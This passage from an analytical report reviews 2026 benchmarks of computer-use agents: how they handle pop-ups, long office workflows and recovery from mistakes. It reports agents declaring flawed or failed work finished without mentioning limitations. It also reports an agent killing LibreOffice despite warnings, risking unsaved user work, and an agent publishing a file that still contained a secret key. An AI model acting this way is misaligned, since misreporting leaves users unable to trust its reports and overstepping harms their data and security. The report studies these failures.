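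### Step limits, noise rates and model age

Short step limits can turn a harmless delay into a failure. If a task takes nine steps and the limit is ten, an agent that closes two notices runs out of steps. *RealGUINoise* allows ten steps, which seems fair to people, since human testers completed a sample of its noisy tasks within that limit. Sun and colleagues give their limit as ten in one place and 15 in another. Bai and colleagues still found large losses with a limit of 100 steps, so short limits can't explain the whole effect.

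The length of the task probably matters more. *PrecogUI* (2026), which proposes an agent that tries to anticipate disturbances, reports that every existing agent it tested completed more than 91% of tasks shorter than five steps despite pop-ups, black screens and freezes. In a longer task, disturbances have more chances to appear, and the agent has a longer plan to keep track of.

The benchmarks also disturb screens far more often than ordinary software does. Few websites ignore a third of all clicks, and AgentHijack adds a disturbance to every task in its disturbed condition. If a pop-up lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 70% but appears in only one task in ten, the overall success rate falls by just two points, to 88%. The benchmark losses therefore measure the effect of a disturbance when one occurs. A company would also need to know how often its own software produces disturbances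 to estimate how far its agent's success rate would fall.

The most serious limitation of these four benchmarks is the age of the models they tested. The newest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and none of the four tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or anything later. The optimists' prediction that losses will shrink with each generation is therefore largely untested, and the limited evidence doesn't support it. In *StressWeb*, GPT-5.2 lost about 28% of its undisturbed score when pop-ups appeared, and the older o4-mini lost about 18%.

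Common pop-ups evidently don't often stop the agents that score about 97% on Online-Mind2Web's live sites. But developers have had plenty of time to prepare for cookie notices. An unannounced double-click rule is a better test of whether an agent can adapt, and the published results for it include no models newer than 2025.

### The moving pop-up

One disturbance in *OSWorld 2.0* exposes a weakness in the screenshot loop itself. It is the moving pop-up in the Paris hotel task, an advertisement with a countdown timer that offers "Save $88 and travel tonight" and drifts continuously around the results page. The agent has to close it before it can click on the hotel. In one run, the attempt went like this:

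1. The harness takes a screenshot, which shows the advertisement in the upper right corner.
2. The model finds the Close button in the image and works out its coordinates.
3. While the model is thinking, the advertisement moves.
4. The harness clicks at the coordinates, where the button no longer is.
5. A new screenshot shows the advertisement in the lower left, and the agent starts again.

By the third screenshot the advertisement was in the middle right. The agent noted that "the popup keeps reappearing", which suggests that it mistook one moving window for a popup that kept closing and reopening elsewhere. The two can look the same in a series of still images. The agent had read each screenshot correctly and aimed at the right place, but the advertisement had moved by the time it clicked.

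The benchmark's team goes too far in calling this a structural limitation that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for while the target keeps moving. The team itself reports that Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement and reached the checkout. GPT-5.5 also reached it, by calling the site's hidden endpoints. An agent can sometimes avoid having to chase the target, for example by using the keyboard.

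Still, agents do badly when the screen keeps changing. GPT-5.5 completed three of the six tasks of this kind with the help of scripts, Opus 4.7 completed two, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3 completed none. Only the picture changes in these tasks, unlike those in which a new message changes what the agent should do.

### Faster models and continuous video

A faster model would help only if it were fast enough for the particular target. Suppose the Close button is 30 pixels wide and moves sideways at 100 pixels per second. A click aimed at its centre lands on the button only if it arrives within 0.15 seconds of the screenshot. If the model takes six seconds, the button has moved 600 pixels. A model ten times as fast would still miss, because the button would have moved 60 pixels. If the button moved at only ten pixels per second, the faster model would hit it and the slower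 one wouldn't.

Batching adds to the delay. The harness for *OSWorld 2.0* pauses for three seconds after each action. If it also pauses between actions in a batch, the fifth action comes at least 12 seconds after the screenshot the model based it on.

An agent that thinks faster can also do worse on a slow page, because it is more likely to look before the page has finished loading. Waiting already makes up 13.9% of agents' actions in the benchmark, and a faster agent may have to wait more often.

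With continuous video, which the benchmark's team favours, an agent would see the advertisement drifting and wouldn't think it was reappearing. It could then aim ahead by clicking at x + vt, where x is the button's position, v is its speed and t is the number of seconds the click will take to arrive. Two screenshots taken a moment apart would provide the same information. But this works only while the movement is regular. If the advertisement changes direction unpredictably, the agent has to see and act quickly, as a person does when adjusting the mouse on the way to a target, so feeding video to a slow model wouldn't be enough. One possible design is a slow model that decides what to click and a small, fast one that follows the target, which is similar to what Steelman Labs is trying to build.

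More speed or video input would do little about the double-click rule or the fake search box, because in those cases the agent sees the current screen but misjudges how the page works. A moving button on an ordinary web page may have a simpler solution. If the harness lets the agent click an element by reference, the browser can look up the button's position at the moment of the click. Faster perception therefore matters most in programs that offer only an image, such as remote desktops and games.

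## Long tasks with hidden or changing information

Problems in office work can change what a task requires, unlike a pop-up or a slow page. A manager may raise a spending limit after an assistant has filled in half the orders, or a form may require a number that nobody mentioned. XLANG Lab designed the 108 workflows of OSWorld 2.0 largely around such problems.

### Building the workflows

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. They learned each field from video tutorials, official documentation and the software itself, then drafted tasks based on online discussions and their own work. The lab also tried interviews, questionnaires and proposals from a language model, but few of the resulting tasks made it into the benchmark. The lab wanted tasks that were long because each step depended on earlier ones, but the model tended to string unrelated operations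 together.

Each task begins in a workspace that already holds one fictional user's emails, bank records, old forms and files, with consistent names, dates and amounts throughout. The lab renamed most of its imitation websites, so Gmail became MailHub and Slack became TeamChat, partly to keep agents from going to the real sites.

In ten of the tasks, new information such as an email or chat message arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should do. In six, information is missing or contradictory, and the agent should ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user, with a limited set of facts about the task. The lab chose it after human reviewers accepted all of its answers in a trial.

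On average, about 27 checks then mark the final state of each task. Code does most of the marking, but a model judges questions such as whether an email suits its context, which make up 11.5% of the total score. Before release, two people completed each task and several strong agents attempted it, which helped the lab find checks that were too strict or too easy to exploit.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

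In one task, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The receipts are in MailHub, the charges are in an online bank account, and the reimbursement policy is already open. The lab describes one run in detail, apparently by Claude Opus 4.7. The task makes these demands:

1. Read a policy. At step 9 the agent reaches the account codes for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It can't fill in the form correctly without them.
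2. Match records. The agent compares the receipts with the bank charges. One Airbnb receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent has to pick out the total, $2,353.99.
3. Recover a missing detail. The form requires an employee number and a cost centre that appear in none of the emails. At step 139 the agent opens an old expense report to find them.
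4. Notice a new email. It arrives during the work and changes the claim, so the agent has to revise its plan and recheck earlier decisions.
5. Ask a question. The evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user before submitting.

The agent assembled three supporting documents with a Python script, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim at step 492. It earned a partial score of 0.76. It entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The lab's account of the run doesn't show how the agent dealt with the new email or the inconsistency.

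The employee number was easier to find than the lab suggests, because the user had told the agent to take personal details from the earlier report. It was harder to carry dozens of small facts across five applications without losing any.

### Completion by task length

Two annotators estimated how long a skilled person would need for each task, choosing from broad ranges such as two to five hours. The lab combined their estimates and divided the tasks into five groups. These are the shares that four models completed, in percent:

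| Estimated human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row covers only 17 tasks, so its zeros could be due to chance. A model that completed 14% of tasks regardless of length would still fail all 17 about 8% of the time. Comparing larger groups gives stronger evidence that success falls on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and only one of the 38 longer ones.

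For tasks under about two hours, length matters less than we might expect. Suppose an agent has a one-in-four chance of getting through each 25 minutes of work. It would finish a 100-minute task only about 0.4% of the time. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each finished 16.7% of the tasks between 90 and 137 minutes. So agents don't simply fail at a steady rate as they work, and the content of a task must matter a good deal too.

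An analysis by XLANG Lab suggests that partial scores fell as tasks got longer. The average partial score across five models was below 30% on 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours, compared with 57.4% of the tasks that take between half an hour and two hours. The lab nevertheless says that partial scores stayed high even on the longest workflows, and both leading models did average about 49% over the whole benchmark.

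### Ten kinds of difficulty

The lab tagged each task with one or more of ten difficulties. The table gives partial scores and completion rates in percent:

| What the agent must do | Tasks | GPT-5.5, partial | GPT-5.5, completed | Opus 4.7, partial | Opus 4.7, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine facts from several sources | 46 | 52.4 | 13.0 | 52.9 | 13.0 |
| Place, align or measure something exactly | 45 | 51.2 | 11.1 | 43.9 | 13.3 |
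| Work out details that the instruction leaves out | 43 | 47.3 | 14.0 | 50.4 | 18.6 |
| Keep many records correct at once | 43 | 50.6 | 14.0 | 52.5 | 11.6 |
| Decide which of several conflicting sources to trust | 39 | 51.4 | 20.5 | 48.0 | 15.4 |
| Edit images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 47.0 | 6.7 | 44.0 | 13.3 |
| Follow a guide, a video or an earlier example | 22 | 37.5 | 9.1 | 43.2 | 9.1 |
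| React to information that arrives mid-task | 10 | 46.2 | 30.0 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Act on a screen that keeps moving | 6 | 57.8 | 50.0 | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Ask the user about a problem | 6 | 43.1 | 16.7 | 52.0 | 16.7 |

According to the lab, agents scored lowest on four of these difficulties: working out missing details, keeping many records correct, resolving conflicts and reacting to new information. All four require the agent to recover or maintain facts that aren't in front of it. But the two leading models' scores don't support that ranking. Their partial scores on the four difficulties ranged from 45.1% to 52.5%, close to their overall averages, and both did worse at following tutorials. Each also completed three of the ten tasks with changing information, about twice its usual rate.

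The lab doesn't rely on these scores alone, because an agent may fail before it reaches the difficulty or avoid it with a shortcut. The lab also labelled runs by three of the models according to whether the agent handled the difficulty, was blocked by it or never really faced it. These labels are a better guide in principle, but someone has to judge why each run failed, and a long run can fail for several reasons.

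New information seems to have lowered weaker models' scores more. Sonnet 4.6 had a partial score of 22.0% on the ten tasks with changing information, about half its overall score of 41.5%. Ten tasks are too few to establish much, but the gap suggests that better models had already begun to overcome this weakness by June.

### Losing track of the task

XLANG Lab concludes that agents carry out single actions well but can't keep track of the whole task over hundreds of steps. They forget a rule they read earlier, miss a message or keep following a plan that no longer applies.

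Its clearest example is the purchase-order task, in which the agent applies a manager's rules to a list of requests. While the agent is reading one employee's request, the manager reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. Later the manager raises the limit on hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent then has to recheck earlier orders, because some it rejected may now be acceptable and some it approved may name the wrong supplier. Working out which earlier decisions depended on the old rules is harder than reading the new message.

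The lab also analysed what went wrong across all the runs, again using labels that GPT-5.5 assigned and people checked. A run could receive several labels, and the figures are percentages of runs:

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible or partly complete result that missed the exact requirements | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83.3 | 79.6 |
| Repeated retries without progress | 56.5 | 90.7 |
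| Drifted from the goal or its constraints | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| Misread or couldn't reliably use the screen | 20.4 | 46.3 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 0.9 | 24.1 |

About half the runs showed some drift, which supports the lab's diagnosis. But the lab goes too far when it says the failures don't come from basic control of the interface. Opus 4.7 had trouble with the screen in nearly half its runs, and GPT-5.5's lower figure partly reflects how often it worked through code instead.

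Some failures also come from a lack of knowledge. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a metal bracket in a design program from an engineering drawing. After 202 steps it had produced a recognisable bracket, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run scored 0.35. The agent had no messages or other applications to keep track of, and it failed because it couldn't turn the drawing into exact geometry.

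### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

GPT-5.5, which worked mostly through code, typically stopped once it had produced a plausible result. It almost never ran out of steps, which helps explain why larger step budgets hardly raised its completion rate. In a video-editing task, it made a clip that resembled the reference but lacked the editable timeline the task required.

Opus 4.7 kept trying but worked in a disorganised way, and about a quarter of its runs reached the step or time limit. In the same video task, it built part of the timeline. In the expense claim, it carried most of the evidence through a long series of forms but got the last details wrong.

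In one case, Opus 4.7 also showed better judgment about when to ask for help. A student had asked the agent to complete a visa form, but the bank certificate showed $12,000 and the programme cost $18,000. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate and checked it before submitting the form. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. According to the lab's description of the task, Opus 4.7 also questioned the replacement certificate because it was in a hidden folder with a random name. The simulated user may have simply delivered the file that way, so the agent was probably being careful about a quirk of the test.

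On the six tasks where the agent needs to ask a question, Opus 4.7 had a higher partial score than GPT-5.5 (52.0% vs. 43.1%). But each model completed only one of the six, so the difference may not mean much.

### A personal assistant's tasks

Three other benchmarks from May and June 2026 test long tasks, and their results only partly overlap with those of OSWorld 2.0. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the computer of Michael Scott, the office manager in the American television series *The Office*. It holds 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and years of other clutter, spread over 17 imitation web services. The 184 tasks are things a person might ask an assistant to do, such as working out whether they can afford two holidays they have booked.

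Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks, far more than any agent managed on OSWorld 2.0. Its completion rate fell from 66% on tasks in a single application to 36% on tasks with seven or more. GPT-5.5 completed 29.3% overall and 4.5% of the tasks with seven or more applications. The limit of 100 turns may have lowered Opus's score, since its results were still improving when it ran out of turns.

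Jang and colleagues sorted the explanations for failed checks into five types. Two of these types, stopping too early and skipping a required application, made up about 77% of the explanations. GPT models accounted for two thirds of the early stops, which fits GPT-5.5's behaviour on OSWorld 2.0.

One result doesn't fit the idea that hidden information is the main obstacle. Opus 4.6 did best on tasks that asked it to infer an unstated habit from many records, such as how much Scott usually tips. It completed 82% of these tasks and 54% of simple lookups, though the samples were only 11 and 13 tasks. The user asks for the hidden fact directly in these tasks, whereas in the expense claim the agent has to realise for itself that something has changed, which may be harder.

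### Errors that spread

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 23 real open-source business systems, including accounting and customer-management programs. Agents had to work through the browser and couldn't run scripts or reach the databases, which ruled out most of the shortcuts available on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9%, close to its 49% on OSWorld 2.0, but completed only four of the 106 tasks (3.8%).

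Partial scores here fell with length, from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on those with the longest runs. Every model also passed fewer checks late in a task than early on. Shi and colleagues think agents lose context as they work.

One of the paper's own cases suggests another explanation. An agent running on Opus 4.6 had to enter a company called Arcturus Digital as a customer and then bill it. The agent filled in the names of both the company and its contact, Elena Vasquez, and the accounting program created Vasquez as an individual customer instead. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record. When a report listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000, the agent took this as proof of success. It lost 10 of the 33 points, one for the customer check and nine for four later checks that depended on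 it.

The agent misunderstood a form, and everything that depended on that form was wrong, though it hadn't forgotten anything. Such errors would make late checks fail more often even for an agent with a perfect memory, so the decline doesn't by itself show that agents lose track.

In a better example of lost state, the same model noticed at step 124 that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. By step 165 it had recorded the bill as finished, and the date was still wrong at the end.

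### Professional projects

For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 professionals for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The benchmark covers 55 fields, from manufacturing to radiology, and most tasks combine graphical programs with code. The team has published about 150 of its 1,490 tasks.

In the June results, the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest tier and none of the 38 in the hardest tier, where no agent passed more than one.

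The team attributed roughly three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. It concluded that a lack of domain knowledge limits agents more than an inability to carry out the work. Agents that didn't know the professional software often improvised a script instead of using it.

That conclusion differs from XLANG Lab's, probably in large part because the tasks differ. Projects from 55 professions test professional knowledge. OSWorld 2.0's annotators learned many of their fields from tutorials, so their tasks should require less of that knowledge, and a larger share of failures should have other causes.

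The two diagnoses can also be hard to tell apart. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam*, an agent had to examine nine chest X-rays and decide which of two readers had marked each one correctly. It looked closely at only a few, then relied on coordinates and rules of thumb for the rest. It may have lacked a radiologist's skill at reading X-rays, or it may have stopped doing the task properly partway through.

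The main results from the original tests are:

| Benchmark | Best agent | Completed | Partial score | Main reasons given for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Losing track of the task's state |
| MyPCBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% | Stopping early, skipping an application |
| SaaS-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8% | 43.9% | Never creating a required record |
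| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | 11.2% to 64.7%, by tier | Lack of domain knowledge |

On all four benchmarks, agents get through much more of the work than their rate of finished tasks suggests. On the three that break results down by task length or number of applications, agents also do worse when tasks are longer or involve more applications. The benchmark results point to different causes. Losing track of the task is a real weakness, but I don't think the evidence shows that it is the main one.

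### Notes, questions and newer models

These analyses all cover models from mid-2026 or earlier, and developers have since worked on several of the same weaknesses. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness usually summarizes the earlier work, and each summary can omit a detail such as the rule for a daily allowance. In Codex, OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything it didn't write down.

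The feature was experimental and optional when Astra launched in September. OpenAI ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its developer interface, so the feature probably did not contribute to Astra's 72.6% partial score on OSWorld 2.0. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding information within a single context window. It scored 96.3%, compared with Sol's 73.8%, on a test of locating particular items in texts of half a million to a million tokens.

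Searchable notes should help an agent that forgets something it has read. They won't help if the agent never opened the message, which is how Opus 4.7 failed the purchase-order task, or if it misjudges what matters. In one run described in *OSWorld 2.0*, Sonnet 4.6 saw a secret access key in a program file at step 56 and treated it as a detail of how the code worked. By step 391 it had published the file with the key still in it. The run received full marks for the task, and only a separate safety check caught the leak.

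OpenAI says Astra also asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before making consequential decisions. OpenAI gives only examples of this, so we don't know how often Astra asks when it should.

Harness developers are also working on long tasks, but their scores need careful interpretation. *LongHorizon-Harness* used one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of open-ended checks. XLANG Lab had tested four other models as the simulated user and judge, and used Sonnet 4.6 for both.

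Newer scores don't show whether agents can now finish the longest workflows. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists a completion rate of 44.33% for the better of Claude Opus 5's entries, but doesn't break it down by task length. That rate is equivalent to about 48 of the 108 tasks. Since 91 of the tasks take people less than 163 minutes, Opus 5 could have reached its score without finishing any of the 17 longest.

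Scores on Agents' Last Exam are even harder to compare over time. Claude Fable 5 scored 22.0% in the June results, but OpenAI lists it at 48.7%, so the two sets of figures evidently come from different versions, settings or ways of scoring. The 59.3% that OpenAI lists for Astra therefore can't be compared directly with June's 24.0%.

The most recent scores for changing requirements come from coding rather than on-screen work. SlopCode Bench, which Snorkel AI lists beside OSWorld 2.0, measures how well agents cope as a program's requirements change. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 32.14%, ahead of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra (31.63%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (29.59%).

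## Noticing and repairing mistakes

A person who works on something for two hours usually makes several mistakes but still finishes, because they notice and fix most of them. Agents need the same skill, called recovery. When a pop-up or a forgotten rule, for example, leads to a mistake, the agent has to notice that something has gone wrong, find the cause, repair it and resume the task.

### One wrong date

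Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room for 12 June, order lunch and email an invitation to 40 guests. The calendar in the booking form opens on July. The agent clicks on 12 without checking the month and books Room 4, which is free on 12 July. To recover, it has to get through four stages:

1. Detection. The confirmation page reads "Room 4, 12 July". Nothing on the page marks this as an error, so the agent will notice it only by comparing the date with its instructions.
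2. Diagnosis. The agent has to work out that the calendar opened on the wrong month. If it thinks its click missed, it will click on 12 again and get the same result.
3. Undoing. The agent cancels the July booking, so that the office doesn't pay for two rooms, and books one for June.
4. Resuming. Room 4 may be taken in June, so the agent has to change the room number wherever it has used it. It can leave the lunch menu alone.

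Once the agent has emailed the invitation to 40 people, it can't take it back. It can only send a correction, which won't get a guest's money back if they have already bought a train ticket for July. The agent therefore has to check the date before it sends the email.

### Errors over 300 steps

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. Its chance of completing 300 steps without a mistake is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. For an error rate e, a share r of errors repaired and n steps, the formula is:

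P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

| Steps | No repair | Half as many errors, no repair | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 74% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can usually complete a ten-step task without repairing anything. Over 300 steps, it has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake, so nearly every successful run needs a repair. To complete 74% of 300-step tasks without repairs, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

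The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because many mistakes are harmless. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the screens of ten phone apps and traced 3,718 runs by 11 models across them. In 51.24% of the successful runs, the agent left the sensible routes or looped at least once.

In other respects it is too optimistic. It assumes that repairs take no effort and are equally likely to work at any time, although a mistake becomes harder to fix once later steps depend on it. It also assumes that an agent's chance of spotting a mistake does not depend on why it made the mistake. An agent that misreads 52 as 62 may well read 62 again when it checks. In the office study by Artificial Analysis, some mistakes recurred on every attempt, which suggests that the same model would miss some errors however many times it checked.

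Some actions can't be undone. If one mistake in 20 is irreversible, even an agent that repairs all its other mistakes will complete only about 86% of 300-step tasks.

### Flawed work reported as done

Agents often fail at the first stage, noticing the mistake. In the office study, Artificial Analysis examined 400 finished attempts that had lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Agents lost points mostly by misreading the screen, so many of these reports were probably honest errors. Even so, the person who receives the work can't use the agent's report to decide which files to check.

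Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, found the same problem on websites. They gave six agents 519 tasks, once on a normal site and once on a site with a fault that a competent user could work around. In 75% of the failures on the faulty sites, the agent declared the run finished without making a required change. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed.

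In one kind of fault that tests self-checking very directly, the site reports that it has saved a change when the server has saved nothing. An agent can discover this by reopening the record and reading the value. The six agents failed 70% of these runs, from 62% for the best model to 94% for the worst. The false message doesn't account for all of these failures, because the agents also failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites.

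Across all the faults that call for checking, agents passed 20% to 41% of tasks, 25 to 39 points lower than on the normal sites. People passed 85% of a smaller sample, a drop of ten points.

In 57% of failures by three agents that worked only from screenshots, the agent never declared the task finished, for example because it kept repeating an action that achieved nothing. *GUITester* (2026) describes phone agents that repeatedly press a button that doesn't work until the system stops them. They can't distinguish an action that hasn't worked yet from one that never will, so they don't conclude that the button is faulty, even with the evidence on the screen.

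### Under 7% of effort

XLANG Lab divided the runs in *OSWorld 2.0* into five-step windows and labelled what the agent was doing in each. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each. Checking results took another 9.8% on average.

The lab concludes that more monitoring and self-repair should bring disproportionately large gains. But a low share of effort on repair doesn't by itself show that agents are bad at it. An agent might do no repair because it made no mistakes or because it never noticed them. MiniMax M3 devoted a larger share of its effort to recovery and repair than any other agent tested, yet completed only 4.6% of the tasks.

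Repairs can also be short. In *BEAP-Agent* (2026), an agent that could return to earlier states needed an average of 2.72 steps for each attempt. Opus 4.7 took about 318 actions per task without batching, so 5% of those actions would be enough for roughly six repairs of that length.

The share was small even though there was much to repair. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each stopped or declared success too early in about 80% of their runs. The agents missed some of these errors, but the lab found that they also sometimes saw a problem without changing their plan. It also found that in the purchase-order task, they often failed to fully correct an early decision in response to later messages.

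The agent that kept killing LibreOffice despite its recovery warnings had evidently noticed that an unexpected prompt was in its way. But it didn't find out what the prompt was for, and killing the program put the user's unsaved work at risk. An agent in that position would do better to ask the user.

### Noticing an error and fixing it

To find out which stage fails, a test has to measure noticing and fixing separately. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, did this with 1,216 cases built from agents' own mistakes on OSWorld. Experts studied failed runs, found the action that had caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The benchmark then replays the run through the fatal action and a set number of further steps, and the tested agent takes over. One measure is whether the agent recognises the error immediately, as judged by a model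 from the agent's output. The other is whether it goes on to finish the task. Some of the results, in percent:

| Agent | Errors recognised | Finished, one step after the error | Three steps after | Five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6 | 44.2 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 46.1 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
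| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 34.2 | 27.8 | 23.3 |

Even the best of these agents missed about a third of the errors. But all the cases come from failed runs, which leaves out mistakes that agents had already caught. The agents presumably recognise a larger share of all their mistakes.

GPT-5.1 detected far more errors than it fixed. Adding the grounding model Jedi-7B hardly changed how many errors GPT-5.1 detected but more than doubled the number of tasks it finished. This suggests that GPT-5.1 had often failed to correct detected errors because its grounding was poor, and that better grounding can improve recovery without any recovery training.

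Bu and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that awareness is a prerequisite for recovery. With Jedi-7B, GPT-5.1 finished 44.2% of the tasks one step after the error, although it recognised only 34.6% of the errors. It must have fixed some errors without remarking on them at once, perhaps because the next sensible action happened to correct them.

Delay made recovery harder for every agent. The success rates in the table were 27% to 34% lower, in relative terms, when recovery began five steps after the error instead of one. The extra steps move the computer further from the correct state, and the agent's own record of them can mislead it.

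Planning errors and misjudged progress were also much harder to recover from than slips such as a badly aimed click. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts agents' errors into four kinds, which can be hard to tell apart. If an agent clicks on Export and no file appears, it may have missed the button, misread the screen, overlooked a menu it had to open first, or chosen the wrong step. Clicking again helps only if it missed the button.

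### Going back or starting again

Once an agent knows what went wrong, it can fix the mistake from where it is, return to a point before the mistake, or restart the task. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the last two in *Lost in Recovery*. They took OSWorld tasks that the open model EvoCUA-32B had failed and let the model continue from various earlier points in the failed run. Every choice of earlier point worked better than a full restart. The advantage was largest when the agent had one or two more tries, and shrank as the number of tries approached five.

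In that experiment, the researchers put the computer back into the earlier state themselves. They then tested whether agents could do it. This is harder to mark than it sounds, because two identical screenshots can hide different files or settings. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a successful run and replay its actions several times, keeping it only if it succeeds every time.
2. Stop at some point in the run and let an agent wander off course for one or five steps.
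3. Let the agent try to get back to that point.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts if the screen matched and the task still succeeds.

Agents rarely returned to the earlier state when left to carry on with the task, and EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to go back and showing them a picture of the target state raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. General models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained the most, while models trained to complete interface tasks gained little. Bang and colleagues suspect that training only on forward progress weakens the ability to go back.

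The low rates without an instruction are weaker evidence of poor recovery than they appear. An agent that corrects a wrong date and moves on has recovered, but it hasn't returned to the earlier state, so replaying the old actions would probably fail. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did badly at returning to earlier states, yet it finished about a third of the tasks in Bu and colleagues' test, where any route to the goal counted.

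Bang and colleagues also added instructed recovery to ordinary OSWorld runs. The table gives average success rates in percent over two runs, with the reported variation:

| Model | Without added recovery | With added recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 ± 0.7 | 71.8 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8 ± 0.6 | 41.6 ± 4.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9 ± 4.4 | 51.6 ± 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3 ± 1.6 | 15.7 ± 0.7 |

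These changes are too small relative to the variation to show a clear benefit for any model. But individual runs show how a failed repair can cause a new mistake. In one, the agent had restored a slide except that the mouse pointer was still on the right-align button. It then clicked the button without first selecting the text. In another, the agent didn't recognize that its repair had failed and kept scrolling through a font list that was no longer open.

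### Where runs go off course

OSWorld gives a score of zero both to a run that fails near the start of a task and to one that fails near the end. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, most of which can be attempted only after the earlier ones are complete. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling which subgoal each step in a set of runs was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress. The team used these labels to test an automatic judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol. When judging whether a subgoal was complete, it agreed with people 94.1% of the time, almost as often as a second human reviewer did (95.6%).

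The top model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 75.7%. If each of nine subgoals had the same independent chance of success, these scores would imply a chance of about 97%. A failure rate of about 3% per subgoal, even after any repairs the agents made, would therefore be enough to fail almost a quarter of the tasks.

Dragging was a particular weakness. In Opus 4.7's runs, 86.3% of clicks made progress, but only 41.0% of drags and pointer movements did. The rate for drags and pointer movements was 74.3% with Opus 4.8 and 44.9% with Claude Sonnet 5. These percentages are rougher than the overall scores because the judge was noticeably less accurate at recognising progress than completion.

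Wang and colleagues also counted how many steps agents spent on each subgoal, depending on how it turned out:

| Model | Completed subgoals | Feasible subgoals it failed | Impossible subgoals | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 steps | 10.5 steps | 9.5 steps | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7 steps | 12.1 steps | 12.1 steps | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.7 steps | 18.9 steps | 32.2 steps | 91.0% |
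| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 steps | 28.7 steps | 39.8 steps | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 steps | 8.2 steps | 17.8 steps | 93.1% |
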